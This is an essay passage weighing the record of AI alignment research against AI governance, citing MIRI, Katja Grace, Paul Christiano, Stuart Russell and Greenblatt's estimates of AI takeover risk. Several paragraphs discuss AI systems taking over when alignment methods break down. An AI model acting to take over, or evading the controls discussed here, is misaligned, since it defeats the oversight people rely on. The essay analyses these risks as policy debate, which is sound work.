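MIRI has more hope for international agreement than for research, but little for either. When it explained its change of strategy, it wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Until shortly before, it had put much more hope in research. It changed its mind because research was going slowly and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader opened by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday was.

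If governments won't agree to a halt now, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. It has also gathered statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, according to a summary in MIRI's updates. Such statements are easy to make, though, and talks between the US and China have so far produced no limits on what either country may build.

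Grace is more hopeful in a more recent post, *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She asks what stops Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, from agreeing to pause, since all four say the danger is great. She concedes that they would also need China's leader to agree, but doubts that anyone has tried very hard to persuade him. Her question is fair, and antitrust law and investors are only part of the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators, which is much easier than agreeing to pause together.

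Christiano is only partly the reverse of MIRI. His figures support more confidence in ordinary alignment methods than in a long delay, but not more confidence in ambitious research than in governance in general. He gives existing methods a 70 to 80 per cent chance of not breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and gives a four-year delay less than a 50 per cent chance. By "break down" he means that nobody could use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Methods that pass this test could still fail because companies apply them carelessly, which he thinks fairly likely. He also gives ARC only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and he spends one day a week advising the US government's AI testing centre.

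One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought even this too generous, and saw no technique in use that had a chance of working on much more capable systems. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 also seemed to the commenter to occur at similar rates in all companies' models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. This is only an impression, but if it is right, alignment research has contributed less to the good behaviour of today's models than its defenders claim.

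Other researchers think the outcome depends on both technical work and governance. According to Transformer, Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation, because companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 per cent, with strong political will, to 75 per cent, with almost no effort to prevent it. These are one person's judgements, but if they are roughly right, the outcome depends heavily on how hard governments and companies try, not just on how technically difficult alignment is.

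### Which versions of the argument survive?

The record doesn't justify equal pessimism about alignment research and AI governance. Five cases from each field are too few to estimate either field's chances of success reliably, let alone show that they are the same, and the goals were not equally ambitious. The case for giving up on both is even weaker, because a modest improvement in one field can make work in the other more valuable.

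The comparison between alignment research and governance is still useful as a test of consistency. Someone who dismisses governance because there is no treaty should also dismiss enumerative safety because there is no complete list of a model's features. An alignment researcher who blames slow progress on a hard problem and a small workforce has to accept the same excuses from governments.

The same pessimism is also justified about complete solutions by a fixed date. OpenAI's plan to solve superintelligence alignment by July 2027 and the call for international red lines by the end of 2026 both look likely to miss their deadlines. In both alignment research and governance, the record gives better grounds for expecting partial results, such as a classifier that stops most attacks or a law that makes developers report incidents, than a guarantee or a global halt.
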